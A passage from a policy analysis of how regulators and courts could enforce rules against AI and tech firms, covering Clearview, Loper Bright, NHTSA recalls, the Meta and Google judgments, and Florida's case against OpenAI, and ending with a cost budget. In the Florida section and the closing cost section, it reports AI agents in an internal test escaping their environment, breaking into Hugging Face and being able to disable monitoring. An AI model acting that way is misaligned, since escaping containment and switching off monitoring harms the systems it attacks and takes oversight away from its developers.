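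Two years later the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling and held that the regulator did have jurisdiction. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) explains. Clearview got permission in December 2025 to appeal to the Court of Appeal, according to the regulator's notice, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025). The appeal was still pending in March 2026, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026).

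If the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, the regulator will have less protection than the Commission gets in Luxembourg. The tribunal can reconsider the facts behind a fine and replace the regulator's decision with its own. Clearview could bring experts to argue about how its system handles faces, and the tribunal could prefer their evidence to the regulator's.

### What American agencies lost in 2024

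Two Supreme Court rulings in June 2024 made this approach harder in the United States. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that doctrine. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find the agency's view persuasive.

The ruling matters a lot for AI because legislators tend to write in general terms. If Congress created an AI agency and told it to prevent "catastrophic risk" from "frontier models", judges would ultimately decide what both phrases mean. A developer could argue that a break-in by an AI agent that did limited damage was outside the statute, and the agency's technical expertise would carry no special legal weight on that question. Congress can partly avoid this by expressly authorizing the agency to define a term.

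*Loper Bright* didn't change how judges treat an agency's findings of fact, which generally stand if the record contains substantial evidence for them. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science." An agency's estimate of how often a model escapes its test environment would be a good candidate for that deference.

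*SEC v. Jarkesy*, decided the day before *Loper Bright*, gave people accused of securities fraud the right to a jury. The Court relied largely on the charge's resemblance to common-law fraud. It distinguished *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had let an agency impose workplace-safety penalties without a jury because Congress had created duties that didn't exist at common law.

A federal AI agency would have to guess which precedent applied to its fines. A fine for failing to file an incident report looks like the penalties in *Atlas Roofing*, which the agency could impose without a jury. A fine for misleading the public about safety looks like the fraud penalties in *Jarkesy*, where the Supreme Court required a jury trial. A fine for careless testing might also require one, since negligence, like fraud, is an old common-law claim. The *Jarkesy* majority was plainly unenthusiastic about *Atlas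 Roofing*, so a cautious agency would plan for jury trials in all three kinds of case.

*Jarkesy* is about penalties, so agencies can still order a company to stop doing something. The Seventh Amendment's right to a jury doesn't bind the states, so California could let an AI regulator impose fines after its own hearings if the state's constitution allowed it. Its legislators chose to leave enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general and the courts.

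### How the car-safety regulator learned to bargain

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has faced many of these problems since the 1960s, first when car companies challenged its safety standards. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back its rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had described the crash-test dummy too loosely. The statute required objective tests, but two laboratories following the description could have built dummies that moved differently. A regulator that told developers to test for "harmful manipulation" without specifying the prompts and the grading would have the same problem.

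Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that defeats like this pushed NHTSA from writing rules towards recalls, which judges treated more favourably. But if a carmaker refuses to recall, the law requires NHTSA to prove the defect in court from scratch, and it had failed to do that against General Motors.

NHTSA lost again in 1998, over about 91,000 Chrysler cars that had failed its seat-belt anchor test. The test result depended on where the tester placed a block representing the passenger's hips. The appeals court held that the agency had never clearly told carmakers where to put the block, so Chrysler didn't have to recall the cars.

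Almost all recalls now happen without a court case. The carmaker starts the recall itself, or NHTSA investigates, shows the company what it has found and asks for one. The agency then doesn't have to prove a defect, and the company avoids months of bad publicity and an official finding that injured drivers could use against it.

A regulator that negotiates can end up with a weak remedy. In June 2013 NHTSA asked Chrysler to recall 2.7 million Jeeps whose fuel tanks it considered vulnerable in rear collisions. Chrysler publicly refused, but two weeks later it agreed to recall about 1.6 million and fit many of them with a trailer hitch, which would give the tank some protection in slower crashes. A judge who found a defect might have demanded more, but the agency could also have spent years in court and got nothing.

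AI regulators will probably bargain too, and more readily. A developer can change a model's instructions or filters for every user in a day, so agreeing costs it much less than repairing a million cars. The AI Act also lets the Commission invite a developer to a "structured dialogue" and make the developer's promises binding. In 2024, Ireland's privacy regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and within days X agreed to stop.

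A company offers more in a settlement when it thinks it would lose in court. The Commission negotiated with Google over its shopping results for years, gave up in 2014, and only then moved towards the fine that Google spent seven years fighting. OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to concede much over their summer incidents while good lawyers are telling reporters that the Act doesn't apply. A judgment on that exemption, even one against the Commission, might help later negotiations more than a quiet settlement now, because legislators would at least know what to fix.

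The regulator also has to know whether the fix works. In December 2023, after NHTSA had spent two years investigating crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars, though it disputed the agency's analysis. The recall was a software update that added warnings meant to keep drivers attentive. Four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing 20 crashes in cars that had received it.

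## What courts can order and who checks compliance

When a judge orders a company to change its product, someone has to check whether the company made the change and whether it works. The car-safety regulator that approved Tesla's software update had the same problem. A government can win its case and still change very little if the order is too vague to enforce, demands something engineers can't do, or covers conduct that nobody outside the company can see.

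Penalties are simpler, because anyone can tell whether a company has paid. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and other matters, in a separate case from the one about child safety. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that jurors had found 43,899,720 violations, which at the maximum of $5,000 each would have cost Meta about $219 billion. Even the reduced penalty equals more than five weeks of Meta's advertising revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, when it took in $59.36 billion (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026). A penalty that large may frighten a company into changing its practices, but the company chooses which ones to change.

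### An order to be reasonable

*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) is the standard warning about vague orders. At LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, an employee installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer, which exposed a file containing the personal details of about 9,300 people. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a data-security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information, with outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

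The federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed that LabMD's poor security had been an unfair practice, but it still threw out the FTC's order. It said the FTC had demanded a complete overhaul while saying "precious little about how this is to be accomplished."

The judges imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce the order. The agency would tell a trial judge that LabMD had failed to install some safeguard, and its expert would testify that any reasonable security programme included it. LabMD's expert would disagree. The order didn't mention the safeguard, so the judge couldn't punish LabMD for leaving it out, especially as contempt of court requires clear and convincing evidence. If the judge added the safeguard to the order, the same dispute could arise over another one, and the judge would end up managing LabMD's computers.

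The FTC responded by writing more detailed orders, with specific duties such as encrypting data, training staff and limiting who can see sensitive files. Specific duties are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date, and a company can meet them all and still have bad security.

Judges and settling parties have tried several other ways to make technical orders enforceable.

| Judgment | Main duties | Who checks | How long |
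|---|---|---|---|
| US v. Microsoft, 2002 | Stop punishing computer makers that promote rivals, license protocols | Three-person technical committee | Five years, extended to May 2011 |
| US v. Meta (housing ads), 2022 | Show housing ads to a more balanced audience | Guidehouse, a consulting firm | Four years |
| US v. Google (search), 2025 | Stop exclusive deals, share some search data | Technical committee | Six years |
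| New Mexico v. Meta, August 2026 | Limit minors' use, contact with adults and chatbot conversations | The state, using Meta's reports | Five years, paused during appeals if Meta posts a bond |
| States v. Meta, August 2026 | Limit teenagers' use, check ages | Auditor chosen by both sides | Five to ten years |

### Two technical committees

After the appeals court cancelled the order to break up Microsoft, the company settled with the Justice Department and some of the states. The judgment that Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered in November 2002 mostly barred Microsoft from specific conduct, such as punishing a computer maker for promoting a rival's browser. It also imposed a harder technical duty, requiring Microsoft to license the protocols, or communication rules, that Windows used to exchange information with Microsoft's server software, so that rivals could build servers that worked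 equally well with Windows.

A committee of three software experts checked Microsoft's compliance. The government chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid all three, and they could read its source code and question its staff. But they couldn't testify, and neither side could use their findings in an enforcement hearing, so if the committee discovered a violation, the government would have to prove it with other evidence.

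The committee was most useful in checking the protocol documentation that rivals needed to build compatible servers. Its engineers tested the documentation by trying to write software from it, and they found so many errors and gaps that in 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of it. The judgment had been due to expire in 2007 but lasted until May 2011. Compliance took more than eight years even though the duty had an unusually clear test, which was whether an outside programmer could build a working product from the documents.

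Judge Amit Mehta gave a technical committee a broader job in the Google search case. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but barred it from making exclusive deals for its search engine and its Gemini app. He also ordered it to give qualified rivals parts of its search index and some data on how users interact with results. The committee, made up of experts in fields such as software engineering, AI and data security, is meant to advise on details the judge couldn't write himself, including which rivals qualify and how to protect users' privacy when Google shares the data.

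In January 2026, Google asked Judge Mehta to suspend the data-sharing requirement while it appealed. Both sides' appeals were still pending in early December. If Google gets the requirement overturned, the committee will have much less to do.

### Numerical targets for housing ads

In June 2022 the Justice Department and Meta settled a case about how Facebook chose who saw housing ads. The department said that Meta's algorithms steered the ads partly by race and sex, which the Fair Housing Act forbids. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act, and agreed to build a system to make the ads' audience more balanced by race and sex.

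The two sides then spent about six months agreeing on numbers. They compared the people who saw an ad with everyone the advertiser had made eligible to see it. If women were 50 per cent of the eligible audience but accounted for 62 per cent of the views, the gap, which they called the variance, was 12 per cent. By the end of 2023, the variance for sex had to be 10 per cent or less on 91.7 per cent of housing ads with more than 300 views, and the variance for estimated race or ethnicity had to meet the same limit on 81 per cent of them. While an ad was running, Meta's software measured the variance and adjusted how much it bid to show the ad to particular users.

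Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, reported that Meta was meeting the targets. Basileal Imana and colleagues also found, in their own tests published in 2025, that the system reduced the gaps. But the targets counted views rather than people, so Meta could comply by showing an ad several times to the same members of an under-represented group. The system also raised advertisers' cost of reaching each person, so the same budget showed a housing ad to fewer people.

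A chatbot developer could meet a target in a similarly unhelpful way. If a judge ordered the developer to cut dangerous replies about dieting to 1 in 10,000, it could make the chatbot refuse to discuss food. The state would need a second target that limited refusals of harmless questions.

### The states' settlement with Meta

The consent judgment that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered on August 26, 2026 is much more detailed. According to PPC Land, teenagers get two hours a day by default across Facebook and Instagram and can't use most of either app between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can loosen the daily limit. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. Videos padded with silence or a still image to reach 22 minutes do count, so the drafters evidently expected people to look for ways around the limit.

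None of this works unless Meta knows who is a teenager, so the states set limits on its mistakes. Within a year, commercial age-checking methods must misclassify as adults no more than 3 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 and no more than 10 per cent of those aged 16 and 17. If Meta uses its own methods, the limits start at 7 and 14 per cent and tighten a year later. An accredited outside tester must test every method annually. A state could copy this structure for a chatbot, because it defines the error, sets a maximum and a deadline, and specifies who does the testing. The limits cover only teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults, so Meta could meet them by treating more adults as teenagers, though it would probably lose advertising revenue.

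The states and Meta were to choose an independent auditor together by late October, with Meta paying. The auditor can see internal messages and raw data, but not privileged material. If it finds a serious weakness, Meta has 30 days to write a plan to fix it, which the auditor must approve. The auditor must publish a summary of each final report, but the first is more than a year away.

Meta's reviewers have missed privacy problems before. Under a 2012 settlement with the FTC, the accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls every two years. In 2017 it judged them effective, although the personal data of tens of millions of users had already reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

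The auditor won't check whether Meta keeps its promise not to make misleading statements about how well its safety features for teenagers work, which matters a lot in a deception case. A state can enforce that promise only if most members of a committee of six attorney general offices agree, and only after giving Meta 30 days to propose a correction.

PPC Land mentions no fixed penalty for breaking the judgment. The states would probably have to ask Judge Gonzalez Rogers to enforce it or to hold Meta in contempt. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt over a 2021 order to let app developers link to other ways to pay. Apple had followed the wording of that short, clear order by allowing the links, but defeated its purpose by charging a commission of up to 27 per cent on purchases made through them.

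The settlement also gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. Meta owes about $5 billion of it only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and some of them also make comparable payments. If all three accept the restrictions, Meta's limit falls to an hour a day on each app.

### What the New Mexico judge granted and refused

New Mexico got its order after a second trial, without a settlement. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared Facebook and Instagram to factories that pollute and found that they were a public nuisance. On August 6 he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for mental-health treatment. The state had wanted 15 years of funding, but he allowed five and reduced the amount further because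 other social media companies shared the blame.

He limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month across the two apps, or about three hours a day. That is an hour a day more than the states' settlement allows by default, but he didn't exempt messaging or long videos. Meta must also hide like counts from minors by default, stop most notifications at night and during school, and prevent adults from messaging minors they aren't connected to.

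The judge also barred Meta's AI chatbots from romantic or sexual conversations with minors, and from simulating such conversations with a minor when talking to adults. Meta had said it was surprised that people weren't using the chatbots as intended. The judge thought Meta should have expected users to behave "maliciously or mischievously." Other states will probably quote that when a chatbot company blames its users.

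The judge ordered none of the fundamental changes to Meta's algorithms that the state had sought, according to the Associated Press (2026). He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable," and compared them to putting a factory in receivership to reduce its pollution. He also thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, because they would change which posts people saw. Other judges may disagree about the First Amendment. PPC Land reports that a federal judge had ruled a day earlier that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech.

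Autoplay and infinite scrolling raised the same legal problems, because they also affect how people see posts. Judge Biedscheid accepted that these features made the apps hard for teenagers to stop using. But he thought it would be unfair to restrict only Meta, since its rivals use them too and he had no power over companies outside the case. In his view, any industry-wide restrictions should come from legislators or regulators. He rejected strict age checks partly because they too would bind only Meta, and partly because a federal privacy law limits what companies can collect from children under 13.

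The judge also refused to appoint a child safety monitor because the state hadn't explained what the monitor would measure or what would count as passing. He compared this to letting a pollution monitor choose both the pollutants and the permitted levels. Meta will instead report on its own compliance twice a year, and the state can return to court if it finds a breach. The judge left open the option of appointing a monitor or special master for any requirement that keeps causing disputes.

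One of the judge's own targets is hard to measure. Meta must improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse images by at least 5 per cent over the five years, starting from a figure that Meta itself reports. To calculate the share it detects, Meta would need to know how many images it misses, and the judge didn't explain how to count those. He also didn't make clear whether 5 per cent means five percentage points.

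Meta said it would appeal, and it has no deadline to introduce the new safeguards (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). A few smaller duties do have deadlines, such as a discussion within 30 days about reporting abuse. Source NM reported that the state's attorney general expects the appeal to take "months, if not years." Before the trial, Meta had warned that it could withdraw from New Mexico if the judge ordered impractical changes.

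### Florida's request about new models

Florida's September motion asks a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without independent safety guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *LabMD* doesn't bind Florida's state courts, but the state's own procedural rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids.

A judge would have to decide what counts as a new model. Developers keep adjusting existing models, and an order that ignored this would either cover almost every change or be easy to avoid. The judge could borrow the computing threshold in California's SB 53. The judge would also have to define "developing." The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so an order limited to public releases would not have covered them. An order covering all training could stop OpenAI from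 building a safer model.

"Guardrails" is the hardest word to define. If the order doesn't say which guardrails, it is about as vague as LabMD's "reasonable" security, and experts would argue about its meaning at a contempt hearing. It would be better for the order to describe something an engineer could inspect. The judge might forbid OpenAI from running a model with its safeguards removed on any computer that can reach the internet, and require it to record network traffic on equipment that its agents can't control. That separation matters because OpenAI has disclosed that its agents could disable monitoring.

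The judge could also set a pass mark, such as no escapes in 3,000 test runs, but this would prove less than it seems to. A system that passed could still have an escape rate of about 1 in 1,000. With 700 agents running, as in the July attack, the chance of at least one escape would be

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^700 ≈ 0.50

if the agents acted independently, which those in July may not have.

Outside evaluators such as METR have relevant skills for checking compliance, and a court order would give them access that didn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill. Florida could ask for a committee like Microsoft's or an auditor like Meta's, but it should insist on the right to use the findings in court, which the Microsoft judgment didn't allow. It would also need reports much sooner than under the Meta settlement, because on that schedule OpenAI would probably replace the model before the first report came out.

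Florida's other requests, which Stan lists, have different problems. The state wants the judge to restrict ChatGPT's use of first-person language. Anyone could check whether the chatbot says "I," but OpenAI would argue that the government was dictating speech. A ban on prolonging conversations to keep users engaged would need a definition of "too long." Keeping minors off ChatGPT may be more practical, since Judge Biedscheid found that companies can identify users near 18 much more easily than users near 13.

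An order against misleading safety claims is probably the one Florida has the best chance of winning before trial. In July 2026 a Nevada judge issued a preliminary injunction against Meta after finding it reasonably likely that the company had misled people about the safety of encryption in its Messenger app, according to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta* (2026). But an order limited to safety claims wouldn't stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer.

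### Whether judges should direct AI development

Mike Masnick argues in one of Techdirt's *New Mexico stories* that judges and juries don't know how internet products work or what they give up when they make one safer. He concedes that Meta had suggested many of the changes in the New Mexico order. His objection applies more strongly to AI models, because even their developers have trouble predicting what a change in training will do. Judge Mehta, after years on the Google case, complained that deciding remedies required him to "gaze into a crystal ball."

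An order against OpenAI also wouldn't bind its competitors. If OpenAI had to stop developing models, customers could move to Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer whose safeguards might be worse. Judge Biedscheid didn't restrict autoplay partly for this kind of reason, and autoplay is much less important to Meta than new models are to OpenAI. Such an order would also let a judge in rural Florida set national policy on a question Congress is still debating.

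The best answer to these objections is that someone has to deal with a dangerous company when legislators haven't, and that judges already supervise complicated institutions such as prisons. Florida also says that OpenAI's own executives have called for restraint, but the company has asked for industry-wide rules, which a judge can't impose. Florida wants its order before trial, whereas Judge Biedscheid refused to order changes to the algorithms even after a jury verdict and three weeks of evidence on the nuisance claim and its remedy.

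Florida might have more success if it asked for less. Judge Biedscheid adopted many of Meta's own proposals, then barred the company from weakening its protections for minors during the five years without the state's agreement or the court's permission. OpenAI says it has built more isolated test environments since July. A judge could order it to keep them and let an outsider inspect them, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that this is impossible. But the order would only hold the company to precautions it has already chosen, so it would not address dangers OpenAI has overlooked.

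## What an enforcement case costs in money, staff and time

Florida has to pay lawyers, engineers and experts long before it can enforce the order it wants, and enforcement would then take years of supervision. A careful case against a chatbot developer would probably cost a state slightly more than $10 million over three years, with most of it spent on lawyers and very little on running tests.

### Budgets and staff

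The Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which brought both Google cases, asked Congress for $244.8 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to its *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, as Ortutay of the Associated Press reports, so the division's request for the full year equals less than 11 hours of Meta's revenue.

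| Office | Money | Staff | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, Antitrust Division | $244.8 million, about 60 per cent of it for civil work | 776, including 434 lawyers | Request for fiscal 2027 |
| FTC, all work | $426.7 million | 1,183 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
| FTC, privacy unit | $17.9 million | 71 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
| FTC, litigation technology | $9.6 million | 38 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
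| European Commission, AI Office | – | About 140, some 40 of them on AI safety | 2026 |
| Nebraska attorney general, consumer team | – | Six or seven lawyers | October 2025 |

The FTC figures come from its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, and the agency may not get what it requested. Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* reports that Congress gave the agency $383.6 million for fiscal 2026, enough for 1,100 staff. The FTC had 1,315 staff before the current administration started making cuts, according to *Privacy, AI, and Consumer Protection Takeaways from FTC Chairman's House Testimony*.

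Document review slows cases down. The Antitrust Division reviewed 343 terabytes of data in fiscal 2025, up from 146 two years earlier. Its lawyers often wait several weeks before they can read new material, and the division's leaders meet regularly to decide whose documents to load next. A company can exploit such a backlog by handing over a huge batch shortly before a deadline.

Expert witnesses are another expense. The FTC wants to save money by training its own economists to testify, according to MLex (2026). That makes sense for antitrust cases, but an economist can't tell a jury how often a chatbot encourages self-harm.

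Two budgets suggest that each extra employee costs a little over $250,000. California's justice department asked for $4.1 million to add 16 people to its antitrust staff in 2026–27, or about $256,000 each, according to MLex's *Calif. DOJ wants to add 16 limited-term positions to antitrust staff*. The FTC's privacy unit costs about $251,000 per employee.

### What earlier cases cost

Governments rarely publish what a single case costs, and there seems to be no public figure for either Google case. The federal tobacco suit is an exception. The Justice Department sued the cigarette makers in 1999 for deceiving the public about smoking, and had reportedly spent about $135 million by the time the trial opened in 2004. It won in 2006. The companies then appealed for so long that they didn't start running the corrective advertisements the judge had ordered until November 2017.

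In the Microsoft case, some states rejected the Justice Department's settlement and asked the judge for tougher terms. When most of them gave up in 2002, Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay about $25 million towards their legal costs.

The closest comparison for an AI case is a private lawsuit. The New York Times Company told investors it spent $10.8 million on generative AI litigation in 2024, the first full year of its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Nearly two years later, the suit hasn't reached trial.

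Defendants disclose even less about their costs. Altria, which owns the cigarette maker Philip Morris USA, reported spending more than $200 million defending product-liability suits in some years of the early 2010s. OpenAI could eventually face bills like that, but it can reuse work from one case in another. Once its engineers have prepared to testify about ChatGPT's safety tests in Florida, preparing them to testify in Iowa is much cheaper.

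### Sharing the work

States can reuse work too. New York served its June 2026 subpoena on OpenAI on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (The Innovation Attorney) describes this as a decades-old pattern in which one attorney general coordinates and the member states build a single record of evidence. The Meta case worked the same way. Eight attorneys general led the investigation, 29 states sued together in 2023, and 47 settled. Virginia says its share of the settlement is worth $353 million.

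Large coalitions move slowly, and some members sue on their own instead of waiting. Florida sued OpenAI 11 days before New York served the subpoena. Ten more states have sued since, including Texas (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), so OpenAI has to defend itself in 11 states.

Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts will be considering many of the same claims in parallel. That duplicates a lot of work, since each state has to defeat a motion to dismiss and argue about discovery before its own judge. But the states also get several chances, because a ruling for OpenAI in Kansas doesn't bind a judge in Montana. If OpenAI loses a factual point in one state, some courts elsewhere would stop it from arguing that point again. A state that took no part in a losing case is normally free to pursue the same claims, although OpenAI could argue that eight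 states with the same lawyers are really one opponent.

### Lawyers paid from the winnings

Many states hire private firms on a contingency fee, so the firm gets a share of whatever the state wins and nothing if it loses. In April 2026 the Iowa Attorney General's Office asked a state council to let it hire the firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on these terms to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue (*Retention of Special Counsel*, 2026). Its reasons were that no court had yet decided claims like these and that the case would need many depositions, experts and motions. It also said that competitive procurement wasn't feasible, but didn't explain why. Florida has outside lawyers too, from the firm Keller Postman.

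Fees for outside lawyers can be very large. Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025) found that Edelson, one of the firms doing this work, typically takes 20 per cent. Norton Rose Fulbright could earn up to $371 million, about 27 per cent of Texas's $1.38 billion settlement with Google. In 1998 arbitrators awarded $8.2 billion to the private lawyers who had represented Florida, Texas and Mississippi against the tobacco companies.

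Business groups have objected for years to governments hiring lawyers on contingency fees. In *Privatizing Public Enforcement*, a paper for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute, Nash, Smoyer and colleagues (2020) argue that a government lawyer should be neutral, and that a lawyer with a personal stake in the outcome isn't. If ChatGPT's failure rate turned out to be lower than expected, a salaried state lawyer could drop the claim without losing pay, but a contingency lawyer would lose the fee.

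Critics also say the firms choose the targets. Douglas Gansler, a former attorney general of Maryland who now defends companies, told Bloomberg Government that law firms "always shop cases to the AGs." The same two firms won at least three contracts, from Arkansas, Nebraska and Kentucky, to sue the shopping app Temu. Another complaint is that the firms prefer cash to reform. The Texas settlement with Google didn't require the company to change its practices.

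States reply that they stay in charge. Under contract terms published by the Arizona Attorney General's Office (2025), the office decides whether to sue, whom to sue and when to settle, and its own lawyers serve as co-counsel. In 2010, California's Supreme Court let counties use contingency lawyers in the lead paint case as long as government lawyers controlled the litigation. Some states add other checks. Indiana's inspector general must review each contract for conflicts of interest (Indiana Office of Inspector General, 2023), and the Oklahoma Attorney General's Office (2025) invited sealed bids for its Temu case. Utah limits contingency fees in tiers and Louisiana generally forbids them, according to the American Tort Reform Association's *Attorney General Transparency*.

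The more practical defense of contingency fees is that small states would bring few of these cases without them. Mike Hilgers, Nebraska's attorney general, says small states use these fees because they don't want to risk taxpayers' money. His consumer team has six or seven lawyers, so his argument is hard to dispute. But the same shortage weakens the promise that the state will control the case. In a technical case, the state's lawyers can overrule the outside firm only if they understand the evidence well enough to know when it is weak.

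The complaint about cash is fair for Texas but not for every case. Motley Rice, another private firm, was representing states against Meta, and the August 2026 settlement limits how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. Still, firms paid a share of the money recovered won't take cases that recover none, so contingency fees favour laws with large penalties.

### Counting violations

California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while the state's Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500. Reaching $1 million takes 400 violations under the Unfair Competition Law, 200 in New Mexico at $5,000 each, and 100 in Florida at $10,000 each. It takes 19 at the FTC's maximum of $53,088, which Crowell cites for a law on intimate images.

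SB 53 still brings in much less, because a developer can miss only a limited number of reports, while a chatbot may have millions of conversations. Only companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million can owe the $1 million penalty, which is less than 18 hours of their revenue. A private firm's 20 per cent share would be $200,000, less than the cost of one government lawyer for a year.

The total penalty in a consumer-protection case depends on what the court counts as one violation. New Mexico's $375 million verdict against Meta implies 75,000 violations if each drew the maximum penalty of $5,000. In the state's later privacy case against Meta, jurors counted about 44 million violations, and the judge imposed a $25 billion penalty, or about $570 per violation.

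Florida could count in several ways. The state alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users there, including tens of thousands under 13 (PPC Land, 2026). The numbers below are assumptions consistent with that allegation.

| One violation is | Assumed number | Maximum at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading statement | 50 | $500,000 |
| A user under 13 | 30,000 | $300 million |
| Any user | 3 million | $30 billion |
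| Any message | 300 million | $3 trillion |

No judge would order a $3 trillion penalty, because judges can order less than the statutory maximum and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. But the threat of such a large penalty gives a state bargaining power that SB 53 can't provide.

A state also has to prove how many violations occurred. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each. Two years later an appeals court cut about $42 million because the state had counted sales conversations without evidence of what the salespeople had said.

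Conversation logs could supply that kind of evidence, and the maximum penalty would then depend heavily on the failure rate. Suppose Floridians have 500 million conversations with ChatGPT in a year and 1 in 10,000 contains a dangerous reply. If each of those conversations counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $500 million. If OpenAI's expert persuades the jury that the rate is 1 in 50,000, the maximum falls to $100 million. A state that counts misleading advertisements, or the users who saw them, doesn't need the failure rate, so deception claims are cheaper to prove as well as lucrative.

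### Cases that outlast models

The Google search case took 59 months from the complaint to the judge's order on remedies, and the appeals are still going. The FTC's first case against Meta lasted almost as long, and the FTC lost. The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, and *Big Tech remains top priority for DOJ and FTC* (Lowery, Mounayer and Sproull, 2025) gives February 2027 as the trial date. New Mexico's case took 27 months from complaint to verdict.

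OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, so the newest model in ChatGPT was about six weeks old when Florida sued. If we assume that a developer replaces its main model every four months, which is not extreme, a case as fast as New Mexico's would span about seven models and one as slow as the search case would span 15.

Changes to an AI model during a case matter less for penalties, which punish past conduct, than for an injunction. They also add to the cost, since the state may have to test several versions to show that a problem persisted. Claims about things that change more slowly, such as an advertised promise or a company's habit of cutting safety tests short, hold up better than claims about one model. Most attorneys general serve four-year terms, so whoever files a five-year case may leave office before it ends.

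### A budget for one case

Suppose a mid-sized state, using its own lawyers, investigates a chatbot developer for nine months over dangerous replies to teenagers. It then sues and gets a verdict 27 months later, as New Mexico did.

| Item | Cost | Sourced | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and paralegals | $6.15 million | $256,000 a person per year, from California's request | Eight people for three years |
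| Engineers | $1.54 million | The same annual cost | Two people for three years |
| Expert witnesses | $2.4 million | $600 an hour, the rate Minnesota reportedly paid its deepfakes expert | Five experts, 800 hours each |
| Clinicians to grade replies | $300,000 | – | Three clinicians each read 10,000 replies, at three minutes a reply and $200 an hour |
| Computing | $200,000 | – | Five model versions, a million replies from each, four cents to generate and screen a reply |
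| Document review | $600,000 | Typical federal antitrust investigations produce millions of records | Two million documents, people read a quarter of them, 50 an hour at $60 an hour |
| Storage, depositions, travel | $1 million | – | The whole figure |
| Total | About $12.2 million | | |

The $12.2 million estimate depends most on the assumed cost of lawyers' time. If the state hired a private firm to do the same legal work at an average of $700 an hour, with each person working 1,800 hours a year, the total would be about $36 million. The New York Times Company would spend roughly that much in three years at its 2024 rate, so the estimate may be too low.

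| Change to the budget | New total |
|---|---|
| Private firm at $700 an hour | $36.3 million |
| 20 lawyers and paralegals instead of eight | $21.4 million |
| Five years instead of three | $17.3 million |
| Twice as many expert hours | $14.6 million |
| Ten times as much computing | $14.0 million |

A team of eight lawyers and paralegals is also larger than Nebraska's whole consumer team. If eight states shared the engineers, experts, graders, computing and document review but each paid for everything else, each state's cost would fall to about $7.8 million. Sharing lawyers too, as the eight states suing OpenAI do, saves much more.

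A private firm that spent the same $12.2 million for a 20 per cent fee, with an even chance of winning, would need a judgment of about $122 million to break even on average. That equals 12,200 violations at Florida's maximum penalty, or 122 separate violations at SB 53's maximum. A large win also changes the state's position, since Virginia's share of the Meta settlement would pay for almost 29 cases like this one.

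The computing figure could be far too low for a case about AI agents, like California's, because a chatbot reply costs a few cents but an agent may work for hours. At an assumed $100 a run, showing that agents escape less than once in 1,000 runs would take 3,000 runs without an escape and cost $300,000. Showing that they escape less than once in a million would take three million such runs and cost $300 million, more than the Antitrust Division's annual budget. No state will pay that, but a state could ask the judge to make the developer run some of the tests on its own machines while the state's engineers watch. For the rarest failures, the state would have to rely on the developer's records and on incidents that have already happened.
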